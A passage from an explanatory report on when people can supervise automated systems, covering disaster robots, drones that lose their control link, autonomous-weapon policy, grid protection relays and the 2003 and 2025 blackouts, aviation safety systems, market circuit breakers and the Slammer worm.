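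An autonomous robot could have worked without a cable, which would have avoided snags. But cables also supply power, carry clear video and sometimes let people pull a robot out. An autonomous robot would also have needed more computing hardware on board, and radiation damages electronics. A day's delay made little difference to melted fuel that had lain in a reactor for years, so operators could stop a robot and discuss what to do next. Under the timing test, humans could supervise this work, and the plant's owner had good reason to pay for that supervision.

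Removing the fuel still depends on operators. In November 2024 they used a telescopic device, controlled from a separate room, to bring out less than a gram of an estimated 880 tonnes of debris. They retrieved another tiny sample in April 2025. TEPCO has since said that full-scale removal will not begin before 2037. More autonomy might speed up some of the work, but operators have also had to deal with narrow openings, failing cameras and uncertainty about where the fuel is.

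### Why responders want control

Robin Murphy, an American roboticist who took robots to the ruins of the World Trade Center in 2001, has studied how rescue workers use such robots. In 2004 Jennifer Burke, Murphy and colleagues reported on a 16-hour rescue drill with remotely controlled robots. The operators spent more time working out the condition of the robot and its surroundings than driving it. They struggled to relate the robot's view to what they knew of the site, and made up for this by talking to colleagues nearby.

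Murphy argues that responders often want a robot so they can be present at a distance. They may not know what they are looking for until they see it, and a structural specialist watching the video may notice something that changes the whole plan. They lose that chance if they hand the task to the robot and wait for a report.

These preferences may reflect the robots responders had used, which could do very little alone. Murphy's 2009 survey of robots in mine rescue, which Tranzatto and colleagues cite, gives this some support. It concluded that such robots needed navigation and mapping abilities designed for use underground. By 2021 robots had these abilities, and CERBERUS's supervisor no longer told each robot how to reach its destination.

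The reply is right about driving but not about interpretation. Driving was the smaller part of the operators' work in the 2004 drill, and in 2021 robots that drove themselves still overwhelmed their supervisor with things to interpret. Autonomous navigation frees a person to look at more pictures, but that helps only if the person has time to look at them.

Responders still use remote control. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security brought responders to El Paso, Texas, to assess a version of the robot dog Spot with cameras and an arm. Newsroom America's *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach* (2026) describes how they could send it into a dangerous area while staying at a safe distance. They also assessed portable radio networks, because a remotely controlled robot is no use where the signal fails.

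### Instructions in ordinary words

Language models can also reduce the supervisor's work by letting people describe a mission and leave the robot to fill in the details. *SPINE* (Ravichandran, Murali and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to plan for a wheeled robot that had no complete map of its surroundings. The model inferred the subtasks in a request and chose from a short list of behaviours, such as exploring an area or inspecting an object. Other software checked each choice for safety, and the model revised its plan as the map grew.

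In outdoor sites of more than 20,000 square metres, the robot needed less than half the time and distance of earlier language-model planners and asked its users fewer questions. The trials did not test the conditions that defeated teams in Kentucky, such as smoke, trapdoors and the loss of the link. A robot underground would also have to run its language model on board, and the same group has since trained smaller models for that purpose.

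This design combines a general-purpose planner with a limited set of actions. The model can interpret a request that no engineer foresaw, but it can only move the robot, look at things and report, so a misunderstanding is more likely to waste time than to hurt anyone. The same model would be much more dangerous to a survivor under rubble if it controlled an arm and had permission to shift the rubble.

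### From backpacks to casualties

DARPA's next contest, the Triage Challenge, required robots to find injured people and judge how badly hurt they were. In 2024, teams had 20 to 30 minutes to assess casualties from at least a metre away. In the second year, according to DARPA's *Challenge Event 1*, they also had to report each casualty's location and operate fully autonomously.

In 2025 the teams faced scenarios that included an attack on a transport plane and a night ambush. DARPA added up the injury details that each team identified correctly and subtracted penalties for wrong reports. Scores ranged from zero to 728, for the leading team, DART. RoboScout, from the University of Maryland, scored 630, and Coordinated Robotics scored 546.

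Teams often scored very differently in the two scenarios. DART got 536 points in the first and 192 in the second, while UAS-DTU got 109 and 278. Because some teams did much better in the first and others in the second, a difference in difficulty cannot explain the whole gap. A system that coped well with one disaster could do badly at the next, which is a serious weakness in a machine meant for places nobody has seen beforehand.

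RoboScout won the final of the DARPA Triage Challenge in 2026 and received 1.5 million dollars. *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026) describes the scenario, in which a tornado had just hit an open-air market and left 54 casualties. Some were in collapsed buildings and basements, some were slumped in cars, and others walked around asking for help. The team searched from above with drones it had built itself and on the ground with three Spot robots.

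DARPA also brought people back into the final. In one part, it scored the machines on separate tasks, such as locating casualties and measuring their vital signs, and in the other it scored how well they worked with medics. RoboScout had already tried working with US Army medics in 2025. The medics followed the drones' finds on a mobile phone, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD’s Team RoboScout Delivers Again*, and the Spots could call out to them and listen to their answers.

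The supervisor in Kentucky directed the robots' search, while the medics treated the people the robots found. The medics could check a robot's judgement when they reached a casualty, so a false alarm would only mean an unnecessary walk. They had no such check when the robots missed a casualty or wrongly reported that one could wait.

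## Drones that lose their control link

Most drones, which are aircraft with no pilot aboard, fly with a radio link that lets someone on the ground supervise them. The link can fail during a flight because a hill blocks the signal, equipment breaks, or an enemy jams it by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Nobody can then supervise the drone, and it has only the instructions that people gave it beforehand. A robot in a tunnel can usually stop when it loses contact with its operator, but a drone has to stay up, keep clear of other aircraft and eventually come down somewhere.

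### What a civil drone does

Operators of larger civil drones load a lost-link procedure before take-off. Details vary between aircraft, but a typical one works like this:

1. A timer starts when the signal stops. Links often drop out for a moment, so the drone continues its flight until the timer runs out.
2. The drone's transponder, which identifies it to radar, switches to the code 7400. Air traffic controllers recognise this as a lost link and keep other aircraft away. The drone's crew also contact them to confirm its planned route.
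3. The drone follows a preset route to a holding point away from towns. It may climb first, because extra height often restores the signal.
4. It circles there for a set time while the crew try to reconnect.
5. If they fail, it flies to an airfield and lands, or comes down at a place the crew chose because a crash there would do little harm.

Small drones usually have a simpler choice of hovering, landing or flying back to where they took off. Waiting in the air serves the same purpose as a spacecraft's safe mode, but a drone can do it only until its fuel or battery runs out.

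The lost-link procedure needs to be predictable more than clever. Controllers can clear the airspace ahead of a drone only if they know where it will go, so a drone that works out a better route for itself could be more dangerous than one that follows a mediocre route everyone already knows.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has so far kept most small commercial drones close to their pilots. Its Part 107 rules bar them from flying beyond visual line of sight without an individual waiver, according to *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. If the link fails, somebody can at least see the drone and warn people nearby. The pilot must also make sure the drone will pose no undue hazard if it goes out of control for any reason. European Union rules require manufacturers to give several classes of small drone a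 reliable and predictable way to recover a lost link or, failing that, to end the flight with less danger to other people.

In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a rule that would make drone flights beyond visual line of sight routine in the United States. Drones would stay at or below 400 feet (about 120 metres) and take off from access-controlled sites designated in advance, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. The agency missed a deadline of 1 February 2026 and sent the final rule for White House review on 10 July, according to Harrison's *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (2026). The rule was still under review on 3 December, four days before Congress's deadline, according to Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026).

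DroneXL (2026) identifies right of way as the most contested part of the proposal. In some circumstances, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position electronically would have to give way to a drone. A drone that is out of sight and has lost its control link has no human watching for other aircraft. If it can detect only aircraft that broadcast their position, only the pilot of a non-broadcasting aircraft can prevent a collision with it, and that pilot may struggle to spot something so small. Ryan notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning to prevent collisions between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

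### A Fire Scout heads for Washington

On 2 August 2010 the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter weighing up to 1.4 tonnes, from its Patuxent River air station in Maryland. FlightGlobal reports that the operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off. A spokesman said in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* that the Navy had programmed the helicopter to return to the airfield at once and land if it lost contact.

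Instead it flew about 23 miles (37 kilometres) north-northwest and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. It was flying at 2,000 feet (about 600 metres), according to Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace*, which mentions no conflict with crewed aircraft. According to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*, the Navy notified the FAA that the helicopter was a Navy aircraft, and said it was about 40 miles from the city.

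After the stored procedure failed, the operators regained control by switching to another ground control station, and they landed the helicopter at a nearby Navy airfield. The helicopter responded to that station, so its own radio was evidently working by then.

The Navy blamed a software anomaly that let the helicopter depart from its programmed procedure. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) describes a software error combined with an "unfortunate user action", so the software may not have been the only cause. The Navy grounded its Fire Scouts and soon reported that it had found and corrected the fault. Military Periscope's *Fire Scout UAVs Ready To Return To Flight* (2010) gives 20 September as the date for resuming flights. They would move from Maryland to Yuma, in the Arizona desert, where a wrong turn would endanger far fewer people than one near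 Washington.

Lost-link software, like the safe mode that failed on the Lewis satellite, seldom runs, so ordinary flights reveal little about whether it works. To test it, engineers have to cut the link deliberately in many phases of flight, somewhere a failure can't hurt anyone.

### Finishing an attack without a link

In war, an enemy can also exploit a predictable fallback. An enemy who knows that a drone will turn for home when jammed can defeat its mission without shooting it down. In December 2011, Iran displayed a captured American RQ-170 surveillance drone. An Iranian engineer claimed that specialists had jammed its link and then fed it false GPS positions, so that it landed in Iran while trying to return to base. American officials blamed a malfunction.

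This is a practical problem in Ukraine, where both armies attack with small explosive drones that a pilot steers by live video. Jamming often cuts the picture as the drone approaches its target, because defenders place jammers near whatever they want to protect. The ground can also block the signal as the drone descends. If a drone flying at 20 metres per second loses its link 400 metres from a vehicle, nobody can supervise its last 20 seconds of flight. But by then the pilot has already seen the vehicle and decided to attack it.

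Terminal guidance is software for those last seconds. The pilot marks a target while the link works, and the software follows the marked object from one camera picture to the next and steers towards it. The pilot therefore authorises the software in advance, for a matter of seconds and for one object.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in March 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of attacks that hit their target from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Those figures did not come from a controlled trial, and the drones with guidance may have had better pilots or easier targets. She also reported that Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, out of nearly two million drones in total. Use then grew, and in July 2025 the American-German company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year under a contract with the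 US Department of Defense. Deliveries are a poor guide to how often the guidance finished an attack, since a pilot with a clear picture may never need it.

Fewer reports describe drones that find their own targets. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for targets and select them using AI. Such a drone needs much broader authority than one that follows a vehicle its pilot has marked, although both can fly through jamming.

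### A cable that jammers cannot reach

Both armies also use fibre-optic drones, which keep the pilot in control. The drone unwinds a thin glass fibre as it flies, and the fibre carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone. Radio jamming doesn't affect the light inside the fibre, and hills don't block it. WHOI's under-ice robot, Nereid Under Ice, also uses a fibre-optic link.

Russia brought fibre-optic drones into wide use in 2024, and Ukraine followed. Their range was typically 10 to 20 kilometres, though both sides later flew some much farther. The weight of the spool reduces the batteries and explosives a drone can carry, and the fibre can snag on trees or break. A drone on a fibre also can't manoeuvre as freely as one without it.

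Fibre-optic drones weaken the claim that jamming forces armies to use weapons that act alone. Within the fibre's reach, operators can supervise a drone despite jamming, though the fibre makes it heavier and less agile. The argument for autonomy is stronger for targets a hundred kilometres away, which no practical fibre can reach. But many of those targets, such as bridges and fuel depots, don't move, so people can choose them before launch.

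### The American lost-link rule

The United States has had a written policy on such weapons since November 2012, when the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, usually called Directive 3000.09, took effect. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action.

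The 2012 version required engineers to design semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles so that, if communications were degraded or lost, the weapons would not select and attack a target that an authorised operator had not already selected. The rule did not require a weapon to abandon an attack on a target already selected, so a drone 20 seconds from a vehicle its pilot had marked could still hit it.

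The department dropped this sentence when it revised the directive in January 2023. Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, calls the revision the first major update since 2012, when he led the group that drafted the original. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) still limits most of what the old rule limited, but through its definitions:

| What the weapon does after losing its link | How the 2023 directive treats it |
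|---|---|
| Homes in on one vehicle that the operator selected | Semi-autonomous, with ordinary approval |
| Attacks a particular formation of tanks that the operator selected | Semi-autonomous, with ordinary approval |
| Searches for any tank of a certain model | Autonomous, normally with senior approval before development and again before use |

A weapon that started choosing its own targets when jammed would have an autonomous mode, so it would normally need the senior approvals even if it was semi-autonomous the rest of the time. The 2012 version let senior officials approve weapons that fell outside the old rule, so that rule was not an absolute ban. Both versions let the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive the senior review for urgent military need.

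The change still has some effect, because it is harder to check whether a risk is acceptable than whether a weapon breaks a prohibition. The old sentence required engineers to plan specifically for a lost link, and a semi-autonomous weapon that picked a new target when jammed would have broken a design rule. The 2023 version lists jamming and degraded communications among many possible causes of failure, and requires engineers to reduce the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels".

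Another provision, which matters more once the link is lost, requires a weapon to end an attack or get further input from its operator if it cannot complete the attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. A jammed weapon cannot get that input, so in that case it must end the attack. This works only if the commander set limits the weapon can measure and the weapon can still determine its position, which false satellite signals can prevent.

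The text may change again. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. In late July, Just Security described the update as pending and argued that the definitions needed tightening but not replacing. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a larger change, which would have the directive treat the whole chain from finding a target to attacking it as one weapon system. The 2023 text, which omits the lost-link sentence, applies until a new version replaces it.

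The memorandum also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Nobody can do either while a weapon's link is down. The new directive could resolve this by stating what a weapon may still do during that time.

### Should a jammed weapon carry on?

Commanders have good reason to object to a weapon that turns back whenever its link fails. An enemy could defeat thousands of drones with a few cheap transmitters, and the soldiers those drones were meant to protect would suffer as a result. A drone that abandons its attack also has to come down somewhere with its explosives still on board. The 2023 version makes some allowance for this view by explaining that minimising failures does not mean reducing risk as far as possible by never attacking.

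Critics answer that jamming removes the human when the machine is most likely to be wrong. An enemy who jams a link may also be feeding the drone false positions or setting out decoys. The laws of war require an attacker to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, and a pilot who no longer receives the drone's picture cannot see that a school bus has stopped beside the truck marked as the target.

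Human Rights Watch (2023) objects to autonomous weapons in general, but its proposals would apply to jammed drones. It wants a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, and on any autonomous weapon that targets people. It also complains that the directive never defines the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that operators must be able to exercise. Without a definition, a commander could argue that switching on a drone and choosing an area for it to search was enough judgement.

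A drone in terminal guidance is comparable to an artillery shell, which crews cannot recall either, because little can change in 20 seconds and the drone covers only 400 metres. Few people consider this a reason to ban artillery. The comparison fails for a drone that searches for an hour, because at the same speed it could fly 72 kilometres, over people and vehicles that no operator had looked at. Even terminal guidance can go wrong if the software loses the marked vehicle behind smoke and locks on to another one. The old American rule would have let the drone finish its attack on the marked vehicle but forbidden it to choose a replacement, which seems the right limit.

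Heavy jamming makes that limit more important. If an army lets its drones choose targets only when they lose contact, that exception would cover most flights in areas of constant jamming. The enemy could also trigger it by switching on a jammer.

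## Protective systems that act faster than people

Unlike a jammed drone, the equipment that protects a power line acts alone even when its communication link works, because a person would respond too late. Engineers meet such short deadlines with reflexes, in which a device measures one quantity and takes one of a few preset actions if that quantity crosses a limit. A household circuit breaker works this way, and so does some of the software that blocks attacks on computer networks. People choose the quantity, the limit and the action long beforehand, so a reflex is a very narrow form of advance authorisation.

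### A short circuit in milliseconds

Each end of a high-voltage line has a relay, which takes measurements, and a breaker, a large switch that the relay can open. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* explains the most common kind of relay. It measures the voltage V and the current I and calculates the impedance:

Z = V/I

A line 100 kilometres long with an impedance of 0.35 ohms per kilometre has a total impedance of 35 ohms. Normally, the relay might measure 200,000 volts and 1,000 amps, which gives 200 ohms. If a tree touches the line halfway along, the voltage at the relay might drop to 100,000 volts and the current rise to about 5,700 amps, which gives 17.5 ohms. That is the impedance of 50 kilometres of line, so the same calculation detects the fault and locates it.

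On a North American grid, where the current completes 60 cycles a second, the rest typically goes like this:

| Time after the fault | Event |
|---|---|
| About 20 milliseconds | The relay has measured roughly one cycle and signals the breaker |
| 50 to 70 milliseconds | The breaker has opened and the current stops |
| Up to half a second | The breaker closes again, because most faults are temporary |

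Several relays may measure the same fault, and only the nearest should act. Engineers arrange this by giving each relay three zones:

- Zone 1 covers the nearest 80 per cent of the line and has no deliberate delay.
- Zone 2 covers the whole line and a little beyond, with a short delay, typically a third to half a second.
- Zone 3 reaches well past the end of the line, with a longer delay, typically a second or more. It is a backup in case equipment farther away fails.

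Zone 1 stops short of the far end of the line because a small measuring error could otherwise make the relay respond to a fault on the next line. The next line's own relays normally clear such a fault in under a tenth of a second. The impedance then returns to normal before the first relay's delay runs out, so the first line stays in service. The relays don't need to communicate for this to work.

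### Relays that spread a blackout

The scheme treats low impedance as a sign of a short circuit, but a badly overloaded line can also produce low impedance. If the current in the example triples and the voltage sags to 180,000 volts, the relay calculates 60 ohms, which may lie inside zone 3.

On 14 August 2003, high-voltage lines in Ohio began to fail from 15:05, several of them after touching untrimmed trees. Each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines. At 16:05:57, a zone 3 relay disconnected the Sammis-Star line, a main route into the north of the state. The relay worked as designed, responding to too much current at too low a voltage, although the line had no short circuit.

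Zone 3 relays helped disconnect two more major routes at 16:08:59 and 16:09:06. From 16:10:36 the grid went through thousands of automatic events in less than three minutes. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units had shut down, and tens of millions of people in the United States and Canada had no electricity.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that zone 3 relays, and zone 2 relays with similar settings, greatly expanded and accelerated the blackout but did not cause it. Without them, an overloaded line might have stayed in service for another 20 to 30 minutes before it grew hot enough to sag into something. One line carried at least 160 per cent of its rated load for 20 minutes. Under the timing test, human supervision was too slow because the relays cut the time available to intervene from minutes to seconds.

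People might not have used the extra time. Operators in Ohio had already had an hour, but their alarm software had failed and they did not realise how many lines they had lost.

Other automatic protections limited the damage. Relays opened the lines between the unstable area and the rest of the eastern grid, which kept the collapse from spreading farther. Automatic load shedding, which disconnects some customers to keep power flowing to the rest, helped most of New England keep its power. Northeast Ohio had no load shedding triggered by low voltage. The investigators' simulations indicated that such load shedding might have reduced or eliminated the later overloads.

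### The collapse in Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025, protective equipment shut down the power grids of Spain and Portugal in under 90 seconds because the voltage was too high. A panel of 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators published its final report on the blackout in March 2026.

The failure involved reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work but affects the voltage. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can absorb it, which lowers the voltage. Lightly loaded lines produce it, which raises the voltage.

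In the half hour before the blackout, the flow of power across the grid twice began to swing back and forth. Operators calmed the swings by reducing exports and connecting more lines, but these measures also raised the voltage. They had disconnected some reactors too, because the swings had temporarily pulled the voltage down. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) give the sequence that followed:

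| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 megawatts) |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect (928 megawatts) |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
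| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France open |
| 12:33:24 | The remaining link to France opens and the grid collapses |

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power. The voltage therefore rose further, and more plants reached their limits.

The relays in Ohio had followed their specifications, but much of the equipment in Spain had not. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that at least ten disconnections broke the rules. Some plants disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass, and some measured the voltage in the wrong place. When the Granada transformer disconnected, the main grid was at 417.9 kilovolts, below the usual European maximum of 420. According to Modern Power Systems (2025), the protection had responded to high voltage on the transformer's other side, where the plants connect.

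Even correct settings would have left only a small margin between the highest voltage allowed on the grid and the voltage at which generators could disconnect. Spain allowed its main grid to reach 435 kilovolts, and its rules required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age.

Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Spanish grid operator's own account, puts much of the blame on power plants that failed to control voltage. The panel agreed that many plants had performed poorly, but it also criticised the rules and the manual operation of the reactors. It could not explain every disconnection. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that some plant owners had no recordings of the fault, so more than ten disconnections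 may have been improper.

About 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and operators had no time to switch on the rest by hand. They had also called for a gas-fired plant to steady the voltage, but it would have taken an hour and a half to start.

Automatic load shedding worked as designed but did not stop the cascade, because its designers had prepared for a shortage of power. Disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. The panel's simulations showed that a larger reserve of equipment able to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The panel also recommended switching the reactors automatically, which would add another automatic response to the grid.

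### The F-16's last-moment recovery

Three-quarters of F-16 pilots who die in crashes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Some have lost consciousness in a hard turn, and others are disoriented or absorbed in another task. The US Air Force began fitting an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in September 2014. It works in four steps:

1. The computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began an emergency recovery at that moment.
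2. It compares this path with a stored map of the terrain.
3. When the aircraft has barely enough room left, the computer rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity (5 g).
4. Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, the computer returns control to the pilot, who can also override it during the recovery.

Suppose an F-16 is diving at 45 degrees and 200 metres per second. About 1 g of the pull only supports the aircraft's weight, and the other 4 g bend its path into an arc of radius

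v²/4g = 200²/(4 × 9.8) ≈ 1,020 m

Levelling out along this arc uses 1,020 × (1 − cos 45°), or about 300 metres of height. If rolling upright takes a second, that uses another 140 metres. The computer can therefore wait until the aircraft is about 440 metres up, plus a safety margin. At 440 metres, the aircraft is roughly three seconds from impact.

The system is a form of runtime assurance in which the complex controller is a human pilot. Its designers ranked their requirements: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions came last because pilots would switch off a system that endangered them or kept interrupting low-level flying. The system waits until the last moment to act, which serves the second requirement because an alert pilot will nearly always have pulled up by then.

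Lockheed Martin credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, probably because it is older. Both organisations helped to develop the system and so have an interest in its success, but some of the cases leave little doubt that it worked. In one, a student pilot passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre, and the computer had already begun the recovery when the student regained consciousness and pulled up harder. The laboratory also says that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes, but a dozen rescues cannot confirm that figure.

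Waiting for the automatic ground collision avoidance system was also dangerous. Two F-16 pilots died by flying into the sea or the ground in the last two months of 2014, when the Air Force had only begun to install the system, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading it in May 2026, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

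### Two orders at Überlingen

Airliners carry a system called TCAS to prevent mid-air collisions. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates the time left before their closest approach. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, at cruising height it issues a warning at 48 seconds and an instruction at 35 seconds. The computers on the two aircraft coordinate, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The pilots then have to fly the manoeuvre, which TCAS's designers expected them to do within five seconds, without consulting air traffic control.

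On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident bureau BFU, reconstructs the last minute. At 21:34:49 a controller in Zurich told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later the onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, issued commands for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the contradiction, but the instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his order. Both aircraft descended and collided 36 seconds after the TCAS commands, killing all 71 people aboard.

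The controller had less information than TCAS, whose instructions he was contradicting, and he did not know what it had told either crew. He was working alone at two screens about three metres apart, and maintenance had disabled the visual collision alert and the main telephone line. A controller in Karlsruhe noticed the danger and tried three times to call him, without success. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left.

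By the time of the collision, the Boeing had descended 1,110 feet. If the Tupolev had stayed level, the two would probably have passed several hundred feet apart. The human order was worse than no order because it undid a manoeuvre that both crews had to carry out.

The Tupolev's crew had not broken their own rules, because their flight manual ranked the controller above TCAS. The Boeing's operator, however, taught its pilots to follow TCAS. The maker's guide described the system as a backup to air traffic control, which left it unclear which instruction pilots should follow when the two conflicted. In November 2003, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, the International Civil Aviation Organization gave TCAS instructions priority.

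### One faulty sensor on the 737 MAX

A general rule of trusting the automatic system would have been fatal on the Boeing 737 MAX. Its engines were larger and farther forward than those of earlier 737s, which made the nose more likely to rise in some conditions. Boeing added a function called MCAS to counter this. If a sensor on the nose indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

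On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the pilots raised it again with switches on their control columns. Five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS could act again. This cycle repeated more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. In March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed, killing 157 people.

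Pilots could override MCAS by cutting the power to the motor that moved the tail. The crew of the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight had done this when they met the same fault, and landed safely. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the bad sensor also set off other warnings that divided the pilots' attention. The Ethiopian crew did cut the power, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail back by hand. They therefore restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

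Boeing's revised MCAS compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree. It acts only once per event, and always weakly enough that pilots can counter it with the control column.

### A pause in the market

Some protective systems only stop a process so that people can decide what to do. On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged within minutes in what is now known as the flash crash. The E-Mini, a heavily traded contract whose value follows the share prices of 500 large companies, fell 5 per cent in four and a half minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

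Many investors leave standing orders to sell if a price drops to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down to the level of the next order, much as each disconnection in Spain pushed up the voltage for the next plant. CME, the exchange that runs the E-Mini, had software to interrupt this chain. At 2:45:28 p.m. the software stopped trades for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders but could not complete them (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). The pause began just as the contract reached its lowest price of the day. Buyers then returned and the price recovered.

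CME Group (2010) credits the pause with the recovery. The exchange has an interest in saying so, but the timing supports it. But the recovery was incomplete. FIA, a futures industry association, reports that far fewer orders were waiting in the market afterwards than before. Some shares, which traded elsewhere without a pause, kept falling, and a few briefly sold for a penny.

During the five-second pause, a trader who is already watching can cancel an order, but nobody can find out why prices are falling. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a committee advising the regulators thought that the pause had worked well but might be too short if major news were driving the market. American stock exchanges also normally stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the main index falls 7 per cent in a day, as they did four times in March 2020.

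A market can stop because the buyers and sellers can wait. A grid cannot, because supply has to match demand at every moment.

### Conditions for an acceptable reflex

The systems that worked suggest that a reflex should have few possible actions, a trigger that clearly indicates danger, a limit that engineers have tested, and effects that people can reverse. The systems that failed met these conditions to varying degrees.

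| Reflex | Few actions | Clear trigger | Tested limit | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zone 3 relays, 2003 | Yes | No, an overload looked like a fault | Not for such overloads | One line, but not the cascade |
| Overvoltage protection, 2025 | Yes | Not where plants measured in the wrong place | Many settings were wrong | One plant, but not the cascade |
| TCAS, 2002 | Yes | Yes | Yes, if both crews obeyed | Yes, until the last seconds |
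| Original MCAS | Yes, but it could repeat | No, one bad sensor was enough | Not adequately for repeated false readings | Only with prompt action |

The systems that failed, like those that succeeded, had few possible actions. Having few actions makes a reflex easier to check, but engineers also have to limit the total effect, since repeated small movements of the tail add up to a large one.

The trigger matters more, so designers need to ask what else could produce the same reading. A heavy load can look like a short circuit, and a broken sensor can falsely indicate a steep climb. The F-16's system has fewer such problems because a predicted path into a mountain has few harmless explanations other than an error in the map or in the estimate of the aircraft's position.

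Testing devices one at a time cannot show how thousands will behave together, so engineers can also study small failures. On the morning of the Spanish blackout, protection disconnected two transformers that supplied a railway, although the voltage on the main grid was within its limits. The grid collapsed almost an hour and a half later, and Red Eléctrica has since called the disconnection a possible prelude. The expert panel now wants grid operators to investigate every unexpected disconnection of a generator, even when nothing else goes wrong. Such investigations can help people correct the settings of protective devices that act too fast to supervise.

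How reversible a protective action is also depends on how many devices act at once. A breaker can reconnect a line in half a second, but parts of Spain waited 16 hours for power, and engineers' first attempts to restart several regional grids failed.

TCAS largely met all four conditions at Überlingen, and 71 people still died. When an automatic protective system shares control with people, somebody also has to decide in advance whose instruction takes priority and make sure that everyone involved has learned the same rule.

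## Automatic defence of computer networks

Some network-defence tasks are nearly as urgent as disconnecting a short circuit, and others can take weeks. People who want software to defend networks by itself usually cite the urgent ones. A common example is Slammer, a worm that spread in January 2003. A worm is a program that copies itself between computers without anyone opening a file.

### Seventy-five thousand computers in ten minutes

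The Slammer worm used a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Each infected computer sent copies of the worm to random internet addresses as fast as its connection allowed. The whole worm fitted into one small message, so the computer didn't have to wait for a reply before trying the next address. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that the average infected computer tried about 4,000 addresses a second in the early phase.

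At first, the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds, according to Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*. Starting from one computer, the number after t seconds would be

N(t) = 2^(t/8.5)

| Time since the start | Infected computers |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 12 |
| 1 minute | 133 |
| 2 minutes | 17,800 |
| 2 minutes 18 seconds | about 75,000 |

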